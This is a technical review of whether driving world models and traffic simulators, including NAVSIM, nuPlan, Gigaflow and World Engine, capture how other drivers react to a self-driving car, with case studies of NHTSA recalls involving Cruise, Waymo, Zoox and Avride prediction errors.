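Companies often describe their world models without making clear whether other drivers react. Wayve (2023) described GAIA-1 as a model that generates driving scenes from video, text and actions, with fine control over the ego's behaviour and features of the scene. GAIA-2 added direct control over where other road users are. An engineer can use this to place a car beside the ego at a merge, but that doesn't determine whether its driver would yield.

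Wayve announced GAIA-4 in August 2026. According to Seo and colleagues, it simulates recorded scenes in a closed loop and has an option for some road users to react to the self-driving car while the rest of the scene follows the recording. Limiting reactions to some of the traffic keeps the simulation close to real events, but it can produce odd results in a queue. If the car behind the self-driving car brakes in response to it, and the next car back follows its recording, those two cars may collide.

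In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Engineers can control Waymo's model through the simulated car's driving actions, the scene's layout, or text. Waymo says that control over the driving actions allows "what if" simulations, such as whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

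The answer to that question depends on what the other driver would have done. However, Waymo lists the behaviour of other road users under layout control, which engineers use to set up custom scenes. Its announcement doesn't explain whether the model can also predict how those road users would respond to a new action by the car, and Waymo reports no test of such responses. Its main argument for the "what if" simulations is about visuals. Methods that reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the car takes a very different route, because the cameras never captured parts of the new view. The Waymo World Model can fill in those parts, which is an advantage but is separate from predicting whether another driver brakes.

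### What an action input can establish

A world model that takes the ego's action as an input allows an experiment that recordings don't. From one starting image, an engineer could generate 100 videos in which the ego merges and 100 in which it waits, using the same 100 sets of random noise for both. If the driver behind brakes in 70 of the merging videos and 20 of the waiting ones, the merge caused the 50-percentage-point difference within the model, because the engineer changed nothing else. A single pair of videos wouldn't be enough, since a small change to the input can also alter the video in ways unrelated to a reaction.

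Whether the effect would be the same on a road depends on the model's training data. Even a model that fits its recordings perfectly makes conditional predictions, meaning it predicts what tends to follow an action, so a hidden confounder can mislead it about what the action causes. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* states that for such a prediction to also be interventional, the recorded action must carry no information about the world beyond what the history already contains. This condition fails when drivers merge because the driver behind waved them in and the history doesn't show the wave. Generating the video in chunks doesn't fix this.

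World models can therefore underestimate or overestimate the ego car's influence on other drivers. A model that ignores the car's action underestimates it, as Vista seems to, while one that learns from well-chosen merges tends to overestimate it. The two errors could cancel out, so a realistic average yielding rate wouldn't prove the model has learned how drivers respond. It might still overestimate yielding in dense traffic and underestimate it on an empty road.

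Another limit is that most world models receive only the history and the new action. To answer a question about a particular past drive, a model should also use what happened next in the recording. Without that, it generates a plausible drive that may leave out the event the engineer wants to study.

That paper tested this in CARLA with 186 cases, such as a car emerging from a side street. The researchers ran each scene three times: first with the ego car's original path, then with the ego car driving faster or slower and everything else unchanged, and then with that new path but without the event. A score of 1 means that the generated video matches the second run, and 0 means that it matches the third. Vista scored 0.38 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. When the researchers carried over what the recording had shown, adjusted for the new camera position, the scores rose to 0.70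 and 0.67.

Their method assumes that other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, which is reasonable for about a second after the ego car's action changes. The method can help show how a crash would have looked if the ego car had braked slightly earlier. But it can't show whether the driver behind would have braked if the ego car had stayed in its lane, because it replays her recorded braking whatever the ego car does.

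## Testing and training driving policies in simulated traffic

Developers use simulated traffic to test driving policies and to train them by reinforcement learning. If the simulated drivers react wrongly to the ego car, a test gives the policy the wrong score. The damage can be greater in training, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward, including manoeuvres that work only because of the simulator's mistakes.

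### How a wrong reaction becomes a bad habit

Suppose in a recording the ego car drives at 12 m/s, with another car 12 m behind it at the same speed. In the simulator, a new policy brakes at 2 m/s² because a child is standing near the kerb. Log replay keeps the car behind at its recorded speed, so the gap shrinks by t² metres in t seconds and the cars collide after about 3.5 seconds. A real driver would probably have started braking after about one second. If the collision counts against the policy, training will make it brake later.

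Benchmarks often avoid this by not penalizing the ego car when another car hits it from behind. But this gives a policy little incentive to account for the car behind, as *NAVSIM* (2024) acknowledges about its own score. A policy that brakes hard for no reason may lose no points, even if the driver behind couldn't have stopped in time.

Simulated drivers who yield too readily cause the opposite error. In the earlier merge example, a smooth merge was worth 1, waiting 0 and a conflict −5. If the other driver yields with probability p, merging is worth

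p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

so it beats waiting only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. The true figure in that example was 67.5%, so the ego should wait. In a simulator where everyone yields, merging is worth 1 and the policy learns to push in. In log replay, nobody makes room, so the policy learns to wait even for drivers who would gladly have let it in.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had trained only among replayed human drivers, and so had learned to deal with cars that never respond. The policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of cases in the same kind of traffic. The rate was 0.8–1.2% when such a policy controlled every car in the scene, so that the other cars did respond.

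### How nuPlan and NAVSIM move other road users

The nuPlan simulator can replay logged traffic or run a reactive mode in which other cars follow the intelligent driver model (IDM). The choice of mode affects some planners' scores much more than others. According to *MDG* (2025), a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 89.87 with replayed traffic and 82.80 with reactive traffic, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored about the same in both (92.84 and 92.12).

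*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with a learned traffic model whose cars can also change lanes or steer around a conflict. The table compares the two planners in both kinds of reactive traffic, on random and hard scenes.

| Planner | Random: IDM | Random: learned traffic | Hard: IDM | Hard: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

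On the hard scenes, changing how the other drivers behave reverses the ranking, but this doesn't show which ranking is right. The cars controlled by a learned model move more like people, but such a model can reproduce typical movements and still make drivers yield too often or too rarely. A learned planner may also have an advantage in learned traffic if both imitate similar recordings.

NAVSIM tests policies that drive from camera images. In version 1, the policy receives real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A program then moves the ego along that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The policy can't revise its plan, so this is an open-loop test. The score is

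NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, so either mistake makes the whole score 0. TTC is 1 if the car always keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort.

NAVSIM can't give credit for a merge that depends on another driver making room, because it replays the other cars as recorded. Suppose the human driver in a recording waited for a car in the next lane to pass. A plan that waits and makes half the possible progress scores 0.79 if it is otherwise perfect. A plan that pulls in and hits the replayed car scores 0, even if that car's driver would have made room.

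*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which has two stages. In the first, the policy again plans four seconds from real images, but other cars now follow IDM. Pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The other cars can respond to the ego, but the ego can't respond to them until the four seconds are over.

For the second stage, the researchers prepared images from positions near where the human driver ended up, such as half a metre to the left. The policy plans again from each one. Each result gets the weight

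w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between that position and the end of the policy's first plan, and σ² is 0.1. Positions close to where the policy would really have gone therefore count most. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second.

This tests whether a policy can recover from its own small errors, and all the images can be prepared in advance. The test is hard. On the March 2026 leaderboard, the best camera-based entry, DrivoR, scored 54.5 out of 100, and even PDM-Closed, which receives the exact positions of other road users, scored 56.6.

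### How well the scores match closed-loop driving

Older open-loop tests measured how far a plan was from the path the human drove. This distance is a very poor predictor of how well a policy performs in closed-loop simulation. NAVSIM's scores predict that performance much better.

For NAVSIM version 1, researchers compared 151 planners' NAVSIM scores with their nuPlan closed-loop scores and found a clear correlation. But the closed-loop tests mostly used replayed traffic, so both scores had the same flaw. Switching those tests to IDM cars hardly changed the correlation.

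Version 2 matches nuPlan's closed-loop score more closely. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found that its score accounted for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop score, compared with 70% for a single-stage test. Version 2 needed 13 plans per scene, while closed-loop simulation needed 80. But nuPlan's reactive cars follow the same driver model as those in version 2, so close agreement doesn't show that real drivers react that way. Cao and colleagues make no claim about performance on real roads.

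Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more independent comparison in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using published results for methods that other researchers had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with reactive traffic. The methods' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Only eight methods had complete results, so one or two more could change the correlation noticeably.

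NAVSIM's progress score had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, but its collision score had a correlation of only 0.45. One reason may be that all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by. SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. The researchers attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they say they used a version of the closed-loop score that reports slow driving separately.

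### Taking the ego out of the simulator's control

While these comparisons test driving policies, *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the simulated traffic still behaves realistically when something other than the traffic model controls the ego car.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a competition for learned traffic simulators. A simulator receives the start of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of what happens next. A program then uses those versions to estimate how probable the recorded outcome is. If the recorded driver slowed to 8 m/s, the simulator scores well when she drives at about that speed in most versions, and badly when she does so in none. The program repeats this for acceleration, turning, distance to other road users, time to collision, collisions and position on the road, and combines the results into a realism score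 between 0 and 1.

Many simulators use a model that generates the movements of all the cars, including the ego car, so it can avoid conflicts by adjusting both the ego car and the cars around it. To train a driving policy, a developer has to let the policy control the ego car instead. The model then has to make the other cars respond to a driver it doesn't control.

Schofield and colleagues therefore ran each scene twice. In the first run, the simulator controlled all road users, including the ego vehicle. In the second, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path and the simulator controlled the rest.

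In one recorded scene, the ego car stopped when the light turned yellow. In the first run, the simulator had the ego drive through the intersection without slowing, and the car behind followed. In the second run, the ego stopped as it had in the recording, but the simulated car behind didn't brake and ran into it. A policy trained in this traffic and penalized for every collision would learn not to stop at yellow lights.

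To find such scenes automatically, the researchers subtract the realism score of the second run from that of the first. They do this in two ways:

- The first difference scores all the evaluated road users, including the ego. It can reveal a collision with the ego, but the ego matches the recording perfectly in the second run, which raises that run's score and can hide a problem.
- The second difference leaves the ego out of the scoring. This removes the unfair advantage, but it can miss a collision in which the ego was involved.

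A scene counts as simulator confusion if either difference exceeds a threshold. A strongly negative second difference means the traffic became more realistic once the ego followed its recorded path. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulator had been driving the ego badly.

Researchers tested the simulator TrafficBots V1.5 on 4,393 scenes. The challenge scores only some of the road users in each scene, so they also scored the causal agents, which Roelofs and colleagues' labellers had marked as influencing the self-driving car. With the self-driving car left out of the scoring, the average change in realism was 0.025 for the challenge's standard set and 0.042 for the causal agents, a 68% larger change.

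Schofield and colleagues suggest that this is because agents that affect the ego are usually affected by it too. That is plausible, but the labels show only which agents affect the ego. Causal agents also tend to be close to the ego, so a simulated ego that drives differently from the recorded one is more likely to get in their way.

With a threshold of 0.05, simulator confusion occurred in 16.7% of scenes for the standard set, 18.4% for causal agents and 24.8% for the two combined. The threshold equals the gap in score between TrafficBots and the leading entry at the time, so a change of that size is substantial. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since each run draws only 32 random versions. Running the same scene twice with the simulator in full control would show how much the score varies by chance alone.

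The table compares three simulators on the standard set.

| Simulator | Realism score | Simulator confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP is more realistic than TrafficBots by the challenge's score, but it shows confusion twice as often, so a developer who chose by realism alone would pick the worse training environment. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's low rate of confusion to how it learns. TrafficBots and GUMP generate whole scenes during training and control every car in them, while SMART learns to continue recordings of human driving.

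### What control dropout fixes

The researchers' remedy, control dropout, trains the simulator on similar situations. When the simulator generates a scene during training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of one the simulator generates. The simulator has to make the other road users drive sensibly around any that do.

For TrafficBots, this cut simulator confusion from 16.7% to 7.2% of scenes and the average change in realism without the ego from 0.025 to 0.007. Ordinary realism fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the improvement.

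Both the test and the remedy use the ego's recorded path, because the other drivers' behavior is known only for that path. A policy in training will try many other paths, such as a late cut-in that no human in the recording attempted. A simulator could score well by accurately predicting traffic around the recorded path, yet misjudge how other drivers would respond to the cut-in. Control dropout therefore helps with cars that ignore the ego, but it doesn't remove a hidden confounder, such as a wave that prompted the recorded merge. The evaluation also covered only the simulators, not how much better a policy would drive after training in the improved traffic.

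The challenge's score still doesn't include a test like this. *RLFTSim* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition added traffic-light violations to the score. The other components, listed in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), compare simulated movements with recorded ones. In July 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) still used the 2025 leaderboard, on which SMART-R1, a descendant of SMART, scored 0.7855. Several leading entries now train on scenes they generate themselves, so SMART's low confusion rate may not carry over to them.

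### Training against copies of the same policy

In self-play, every car in the simulator uses the same policy, without using recorded drivers. The policy learns by reinforcement learning from all the cars' experience, and the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does.

In simulation, the policy can try merging in front of any driver, which removes the confounding in logged merges. But it learns only how simulated drivers respond, and real drivers may respond differently.

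In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human driving data. This took under ten days in their simulator, Gigaflow, on one computer with eight graphics processors. Each car got rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements.

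To vary the traffic, the researchers randomize how much weight each car gives these things. Some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. The policy isn't given other cars' settings or destinations, so it has to judge from their movement alone whether they are likely to yield. This resembles the problem of the courteous driver in the merge example.

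The same policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. By the researchers' own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or a faulty starting position. In four others, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car, and in the remaining two, another driver broke a traffic-light rule. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers blamed the policy for only five.

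The other cars in both simulators followed versions of IDM, although the abstract says these tests took place among recorded human drivers. The recordings supplied the scenes and, in Waymax, the routes. The tests show that the policy can handle drivers unlike itself, which is encouraging, but they don't show whether it can handle human drivers.

In a longer test, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. Every other road user in the test was a copy of the policy with its settings adjusted for safety, so the figure measures how well careful copies avoid incidents with each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which tried a similar approach with other software, did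 not reach Gigaflow's performance.

### When the copies agree on the wrong convention

Self-play can settle on any habit that works for all the copies of the policy. On a narrow road, two cars can pass safely if both keep right or if both keep left. If the rewards don't favour either side, the copies may learn to keep left even where people keep right. They would then never collide with each other but would regularly meet human drivers head-on. At a merge, they might learn that the merging car always goes first. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

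Cornelisse and colleagues tried to fix it with very little human data. They first trained a policy τ to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. Then they trained a second policy π by self-play to minimize

L = L_RL + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective and λ sets the strength of the second term, which penalizes π for giving a low probability to something the imitating policy would probably do. The reward was simple: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

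The researchers tested the policies among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. Adding human data cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation model based on SMART and trained on 52 days of human data had a rate of 1.6%. Collisions were also milder with human data. In the researchers' comparison, the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The policy with human data also drove more patiently, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8.

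The rate of all collisions fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, while the rate of collisions that weren't the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. We would expect this rise if replayed cars run into the policy's car when it waits more, although a car that takes longer also has more time to get hit. The increase didn't appear with 30 hours of human data, so some of it may be chance.

These tests show that the policy fits in better with paths that people drove, but they don't show how people would respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policy with IDM cars, and say it is still unclear how far the results apply to real roads.

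Until someone measures real reactions, a developer can check whether a result depends on one kind of simulated driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners against several kinds of traffic, including IDM, SMART and self-play. It also includes drivers with cautious and aggressive styles, though they don't always drive as intended. If a merge succeeds in every kind of traffic, we can trust it more than if it succeeds in only one, but all the simulated drivers could still yield more readily than real ones do.

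### Re-simulating dangerous scenes

Reinforcement learning can also improve a policy that has already learned from human driving. *World Engine* (2026) concentrates this training on rare, dangerous scenes. It first runs the policy through recorded scenes with log replay and selects those where the policy crashes or leaves the road. It then rebuilds each selected scene from the recorded images so that a program can render it from new camera positions.

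A learned traffic model generates variations of a scene, such as one in which a neighbouring car cuts in more sharply. The model takes the self-driving car's planned action as an input, so the other cars can respond to it. The policy trains on these variations and on ordinary recordings, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The researchers compared several kinds of further training on 288 difficult nuPlan scenes. Success meant going four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

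| Further training | Success (%) | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Reactive simulation of rare scenes | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Reactive simulation with generated variations | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on replays prevented many failures but reduced progress by almost a third. A policy could learn to hesitate from traffic that never makes room for it, although the replays may differ from the reactive scenes in other ways. Adding the generated variations to reactive simulation raised the success rate by 11 percentage points and again lowered progress. Whether that is the right amount of caution depends on how closely the generated drivers resemble real ones. The traffic model can steer them toward near-collisions, so they may be more dangerous than the drivers a car normally meets.

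The best-known result comes from Huawei's driving system, which had already learned from about 80,000 hours of driving. Further training cut its collisions by 45.5% in 643 simulated cases in which another car cuts in. World Engine's developers, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), report this figure on their project page as a reduction in the collision rate, without limiting it to cut-ins. Other reductions were smaller: 24.1% for rare collisions at intersections, 15.8% for rare collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and 13.2% for collisions with moving road users in 10,986 common cases.

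The reported results are percentages, without the number of collisions. A 45.5% reduction could be a fall from 11 collisions to 6 or from 110 to 60, and the second would be much stronger evidence. The cut-in result also mainly concerns other drivers' effect on the ego car. The policy got better at braking when someone pulls in front of it, but this is little evidence that it can predict who will brake when it pulls in itself.

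The researchers also tested the two policies over about 200 km of driving in Shanghai. The original policy needed one safety intervention and the improved one needed none. Even if the improved policy needed one intervention every 200 km on average, it would have a 37% chance of finishing this test without one, so the difference could easily be luck.

In the intervention, a driver in the next lane began to move over, apparently unaware of the test car, and the original policy tried to accelerate. The other driver abandoned the lane change and avoided a crash. A simulated car replaying a recorded path would have continued the lane change and crashed, while a simulated driver that yields too readily might never have started to move over.

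### Measuring how real drivers react

To check simulated reactions directly, researchers would have to change what a car does and observe how people respond. They could then recreate the same situations in a traffic simulator and compare the simulated responses with the real ones.

Driving-simulator studies let researchers test dangerous manoeuvres safely. A volunteer drives in virtual traffic while a program randomly selects whether a car pulls in 10 m or 20 m ahead of her, or whether it indicates first. Because the selection is random, it doesn't depend on the volunteer's mood or attention. Researchers can measure whether she brakes, how soon and how hard, and can repeat the test while she reads a message on a screen. But, like the volunteers in Sadigh and colleagues' experiments, she may not drive as she would on a road.

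On a test track, the cars and the braking are real. Drivers can feel how close the other car is, and researchers can give them an unrelated task so that they don't expect the other car to cut in. But researchers can't safely test the sharpest manoeuvres, and volunteers may not drive like the average commuter.

Small random variations on public roads would give the most direct evidence of how a car's actions affect other drivers. When a self-driving car's planner rates two ways of merging as equally safe, such as indicating for two seconds or three before moving over, the software could choose between them at random. The choice then can't depend on whether the other driver waves or is courteous, so a difference in how often people yield must come from how long the car indicates or from chance.

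Engineers would have to count every merge attempt, including those the car abandons, because counting only completed merges would again select the drivers who cooperated. They would also need about 1,500 attempts of each kind to reliably distinguish a yielding rate of 60% from one of 65%, which is feasible for a large fleet but not for a few test cars.

Suppose that signaling earlier raises the share of drivers who yield from 60% to 65% on the road, but that 80% yield in the simulator either way. The simulated drivers then yield too often and don't respond to the signal, so a policy trained among them would have no incentive to signal early.

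Such trials can cover only manoeuvres that the planner already rates as safe, so they wouldn't show what happens when a car pushes in front of an unwilling driver. Engineers would need the track and the driving simulator to study that, and they could repeat the mild manoeuvres there to check whether people behave the same way as on the road. The variations should also stay within the range of ordinary driving because the other drivers on a public road haven't agreed to take part.

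## Crashes and recalls involving wrong predictions of other drivers

Crash reports from public roads show how people responded to self-driving cars, but only in encounters that ended in a crash. In the United States, companies must report many such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They also file recall reports for software with a safety problem, often after they have replaced it.

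These reports seldom explain how the software works. In four of the reports discussed below, the company entered "not reported" in the recall form's field for the cause of the defect. A report may state that the software predicted someone would turn right, but not whether that prediction accounted for the car's own plan. Any causal interpretation of these crashes therefore has to be inferred from the sequence of events.

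The companies also write the crash narratives themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify, from these narratives, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang attributes this difference to the way companies describe their crashes.

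### Forecasts that were wrong whatever the car did

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, leaving it partly in the next lane. A Waymo car behind it in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), there were no injuries, and the company updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024.

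Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a similar crash in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. One of its cars was behind a bus with two jointed sections. As the bus pulled out from a stop, its rear section hid the front one. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) covers 300 vehicles, which received new software two days after the crash.

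Neither error seems to involve the self-driving car's influence on others. The towed pickup had no driver steering it in response to traffic, and the bus would presumably have slowed whatever the car behind it did. A better marginal prediction should have been enough to prevent these crashes.

### Braking halfway through a left turn

An earlier Cruise crash is harder to classify. On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was making an unprotected left turn, with no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that it would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard. But the other driver suddenly left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car near its right rear corner. The crash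 injured two people, according to *U.S. opens safety probe into autonomous driving system in GM's Cruise*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the police considered the other driver most at fault, and this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Cruise stopped its cars from making these turns until July 6, when it installed new software with better predictions in all 80 affected vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that the company filed the recall in August, after NHTSA suggested that this was the right way to inform the public.

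The prediction was reasonable, since most cars in a right-turn lane turn right. The other driver may have intended to go straight all along, using the turn lane to get past slower traffic. In that case, the software's prediction was wrong, but the car's braking didn't affect what she did. But she may also have intended to turn right, then swerved around the Cruise car because it had stopped in her way. In that case, the braking changed her path, and the software failed to predict that it would. Cruise says she changed direction after the car braked, which fits both explanations.

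The impact was near the rear of the Cruise car, so the car might have cleared the other car's path if it had kept moving instead of braking.

Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. Log replay could test this counterfactual claim only if the other driver had always intended to go straight. If she was swerving around the stopped car, a different path for the Cruise car would have changed her path too. The recall report contains no explanation of how Cruise tested its claim.

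### Braking for someone behind

The car's own effect on other road users is clearer in the recall of all 1,194 Cruise vehicles in August 2024. When a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, the software could brake unexpectedly, and whoever was behind could then hit the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible reasons, of which only the first is a prediction error: the software mispredicted that road user's path, the sensors became less precise at close range, or the car reacted wrongly to something ahead.

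A car that brakes because it expects trouble from a follower can create the trouble itself. Suppose both are travelling at speed v. The car in front brakes to a stop at rate a, and the follower reacts after a time τ and then brakes at rate b. To stop without a collision, the follower needs a gap of at least

vτ + v²/2b − v²/2a

Suppose two cars are travelling at 8 m/s, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of 5.3 m if the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², but 10.7 m if it brakes at 6 m/s². A planner that relies on a marginal prediction can miss the danger of the harder stop.

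NHTSA opened its investigation on December 12, 2022, after three rear-end crashes, all with a safety driver in the Cruise car. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 7,632 hard-braking events. Investigators found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these caused injuries and involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

That is about one crash per 760 events, but this rate is a poor measure of the risk of braking in front of a close follower. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, and many of them may have happened with nobody behind the car. Cruise also gave NHTSA data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It had reduced the problem through updates to perception, prediction and planning during 2023 and while its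 operations were paused, from October 2023 to May 2024.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two similar crashes within four days in April 2024, when motorcyclists ran into test cars that had braked too hard. In Las Vegas, the rider was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car braked for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a rider passing between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. Zoox acknowledged in its recall filing that the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked.

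The San Francisco crash is the better example of a forecast that contributed to a collision. In Las Vegas, the car misjudged how hard to brake for the cyclist, and the filing doesn't indicate whether the car took the motorcyclist into account. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four collisions in total, three with injuries. Zoox finished updating its fleet by November 7, 2024, and filed the recall in March 2025.

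### A driver who stopped instead of pulling out

Zoox recalled software again after a crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. A passenger car pulled out of a driveway toward the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered to the right. But the driver stopped in the shoulder lane, and the two vehicles collided. No one was injured. The robotaxi was presumably trying to pass behind the other car and so steered toward the spot where that car stopped.

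Zoox paused all its driverless cars because of an error that the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that another car would enter the lane. According to the report, simulation and analysis showed by April 10 that the error arose only above 40 mph, and the cars returned to slower roads. All 270 affected vehicles had new software by April 17.

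Zoox described the other car as "fully yielding" to the robotaxi, according to Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. If that is right, the driver stopped because the robotaxi was coming, and the software underestimated the robotaxi's influence on her. We would expect a model trained on well-chosen merges to overestimate that influence instead.

However, the driver may have planned to stop at the edge of the lane and look for traffic regardless of what was coming, in which case the forecast was wrong for reasons unrelated to the robotaxi. The accounts also differ on her speed, which would have been a useful clue to her intentions. Zoox described her car as approaching quickly in its public statement but as creeping forward in its recall report, and NHTSA (2025) described a slow approach.

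### Lane changes into occupied lanes

The most relevant case from 2026 is NHTSA's investigation of Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. The investigation, opened on May 6, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), videos show the cars changing lanes into the path of nearby vehicles, or directly into them. In other crashes, the cars failed to slow for vehicles or objects ahead. NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

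One of the 16 crashes happened in Dallas in December 2025. An Avride car travelling at 7 mph began to move into the right lane, where a heavy truck was driving straight on, and the two collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13624*, an unofficial copy of Avride's crash report. The software may have predicted that the truck would make room, in which case it overestimated the car's influence on the truck. Or it may have misjudged the truck's speed or failed to detect the truck. Avride said its cars could make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence", but that doesn't establish which of these errors occurred.

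Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed on August 19, covers 223 vehicles. The company had released three updates between January and March, and every car had them by April 27, before the investigation opened. The new software restricts sideways moves and blocks a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. A later update, which had reached 60% of the fleet by August 8, warns the operator of a possible collision.

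These restrictions could prevent such crashes even without a better model of how other drivers respond, because the car would depend less on their cooperation. But the car would probably wait more in dense traffic.

Stopping can also create a hazard, as another Avride crash suggests. In May 2026, after the three updates, an Avride car in Dallas was merging from the right lane into the middle one when a car from the left lane began to enter the same space without signalling. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15100* says the Avride car stopped to avoid the other car, with vehicles behind it, and lists its speed in the collision as zero. It is unclear whether the new restrictions contributed to the stop.

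An incident in Austin in November 2025 may be a rare example of a delayed reaction to a self-driving car. A driver signalled to move into an Avride car's lane, but the Avride car drove past and made the driver wait. As the Avride car approached a red light, the same driver came out from behind, cut it off and drove away, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13439*. This looks like retaliation, though the driver may just have been in a hurry. Either way, a forecast covering only the next few seconds would probably miss it.

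Waymo's large recalls in 2026 concerned problems other than wrong predictions of other drivers. In November, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### How often other drivers hit self-driving cars from behind

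If self-driving cars often brake when other drivers don't expect it, those drivers should run into them more often. Early reports seemed to fit this. As Jang recounts, a 2017 analysis of California crash reports found that most crashes were rear-end collisions in which another driver struck the self-driving car, usually at or near zero speed. At a junction, for example, a driver waiting behind may look left for traffic, set off when she expects the car ahead to go, and hit it if it hesitates.

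Jang compared more recent driverless-car crashes with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Among the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, the ratio of crashes in which the driverless car struck another vehicle to those in which it was struck was about 0.12. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. A ratio this low can arise because driverless cars rarely hit anyone or because other drivers hit them unusually often. Jang warns that abrupt braking by driverless cars would distort the ratio by causing more drivers to hit them from behind.

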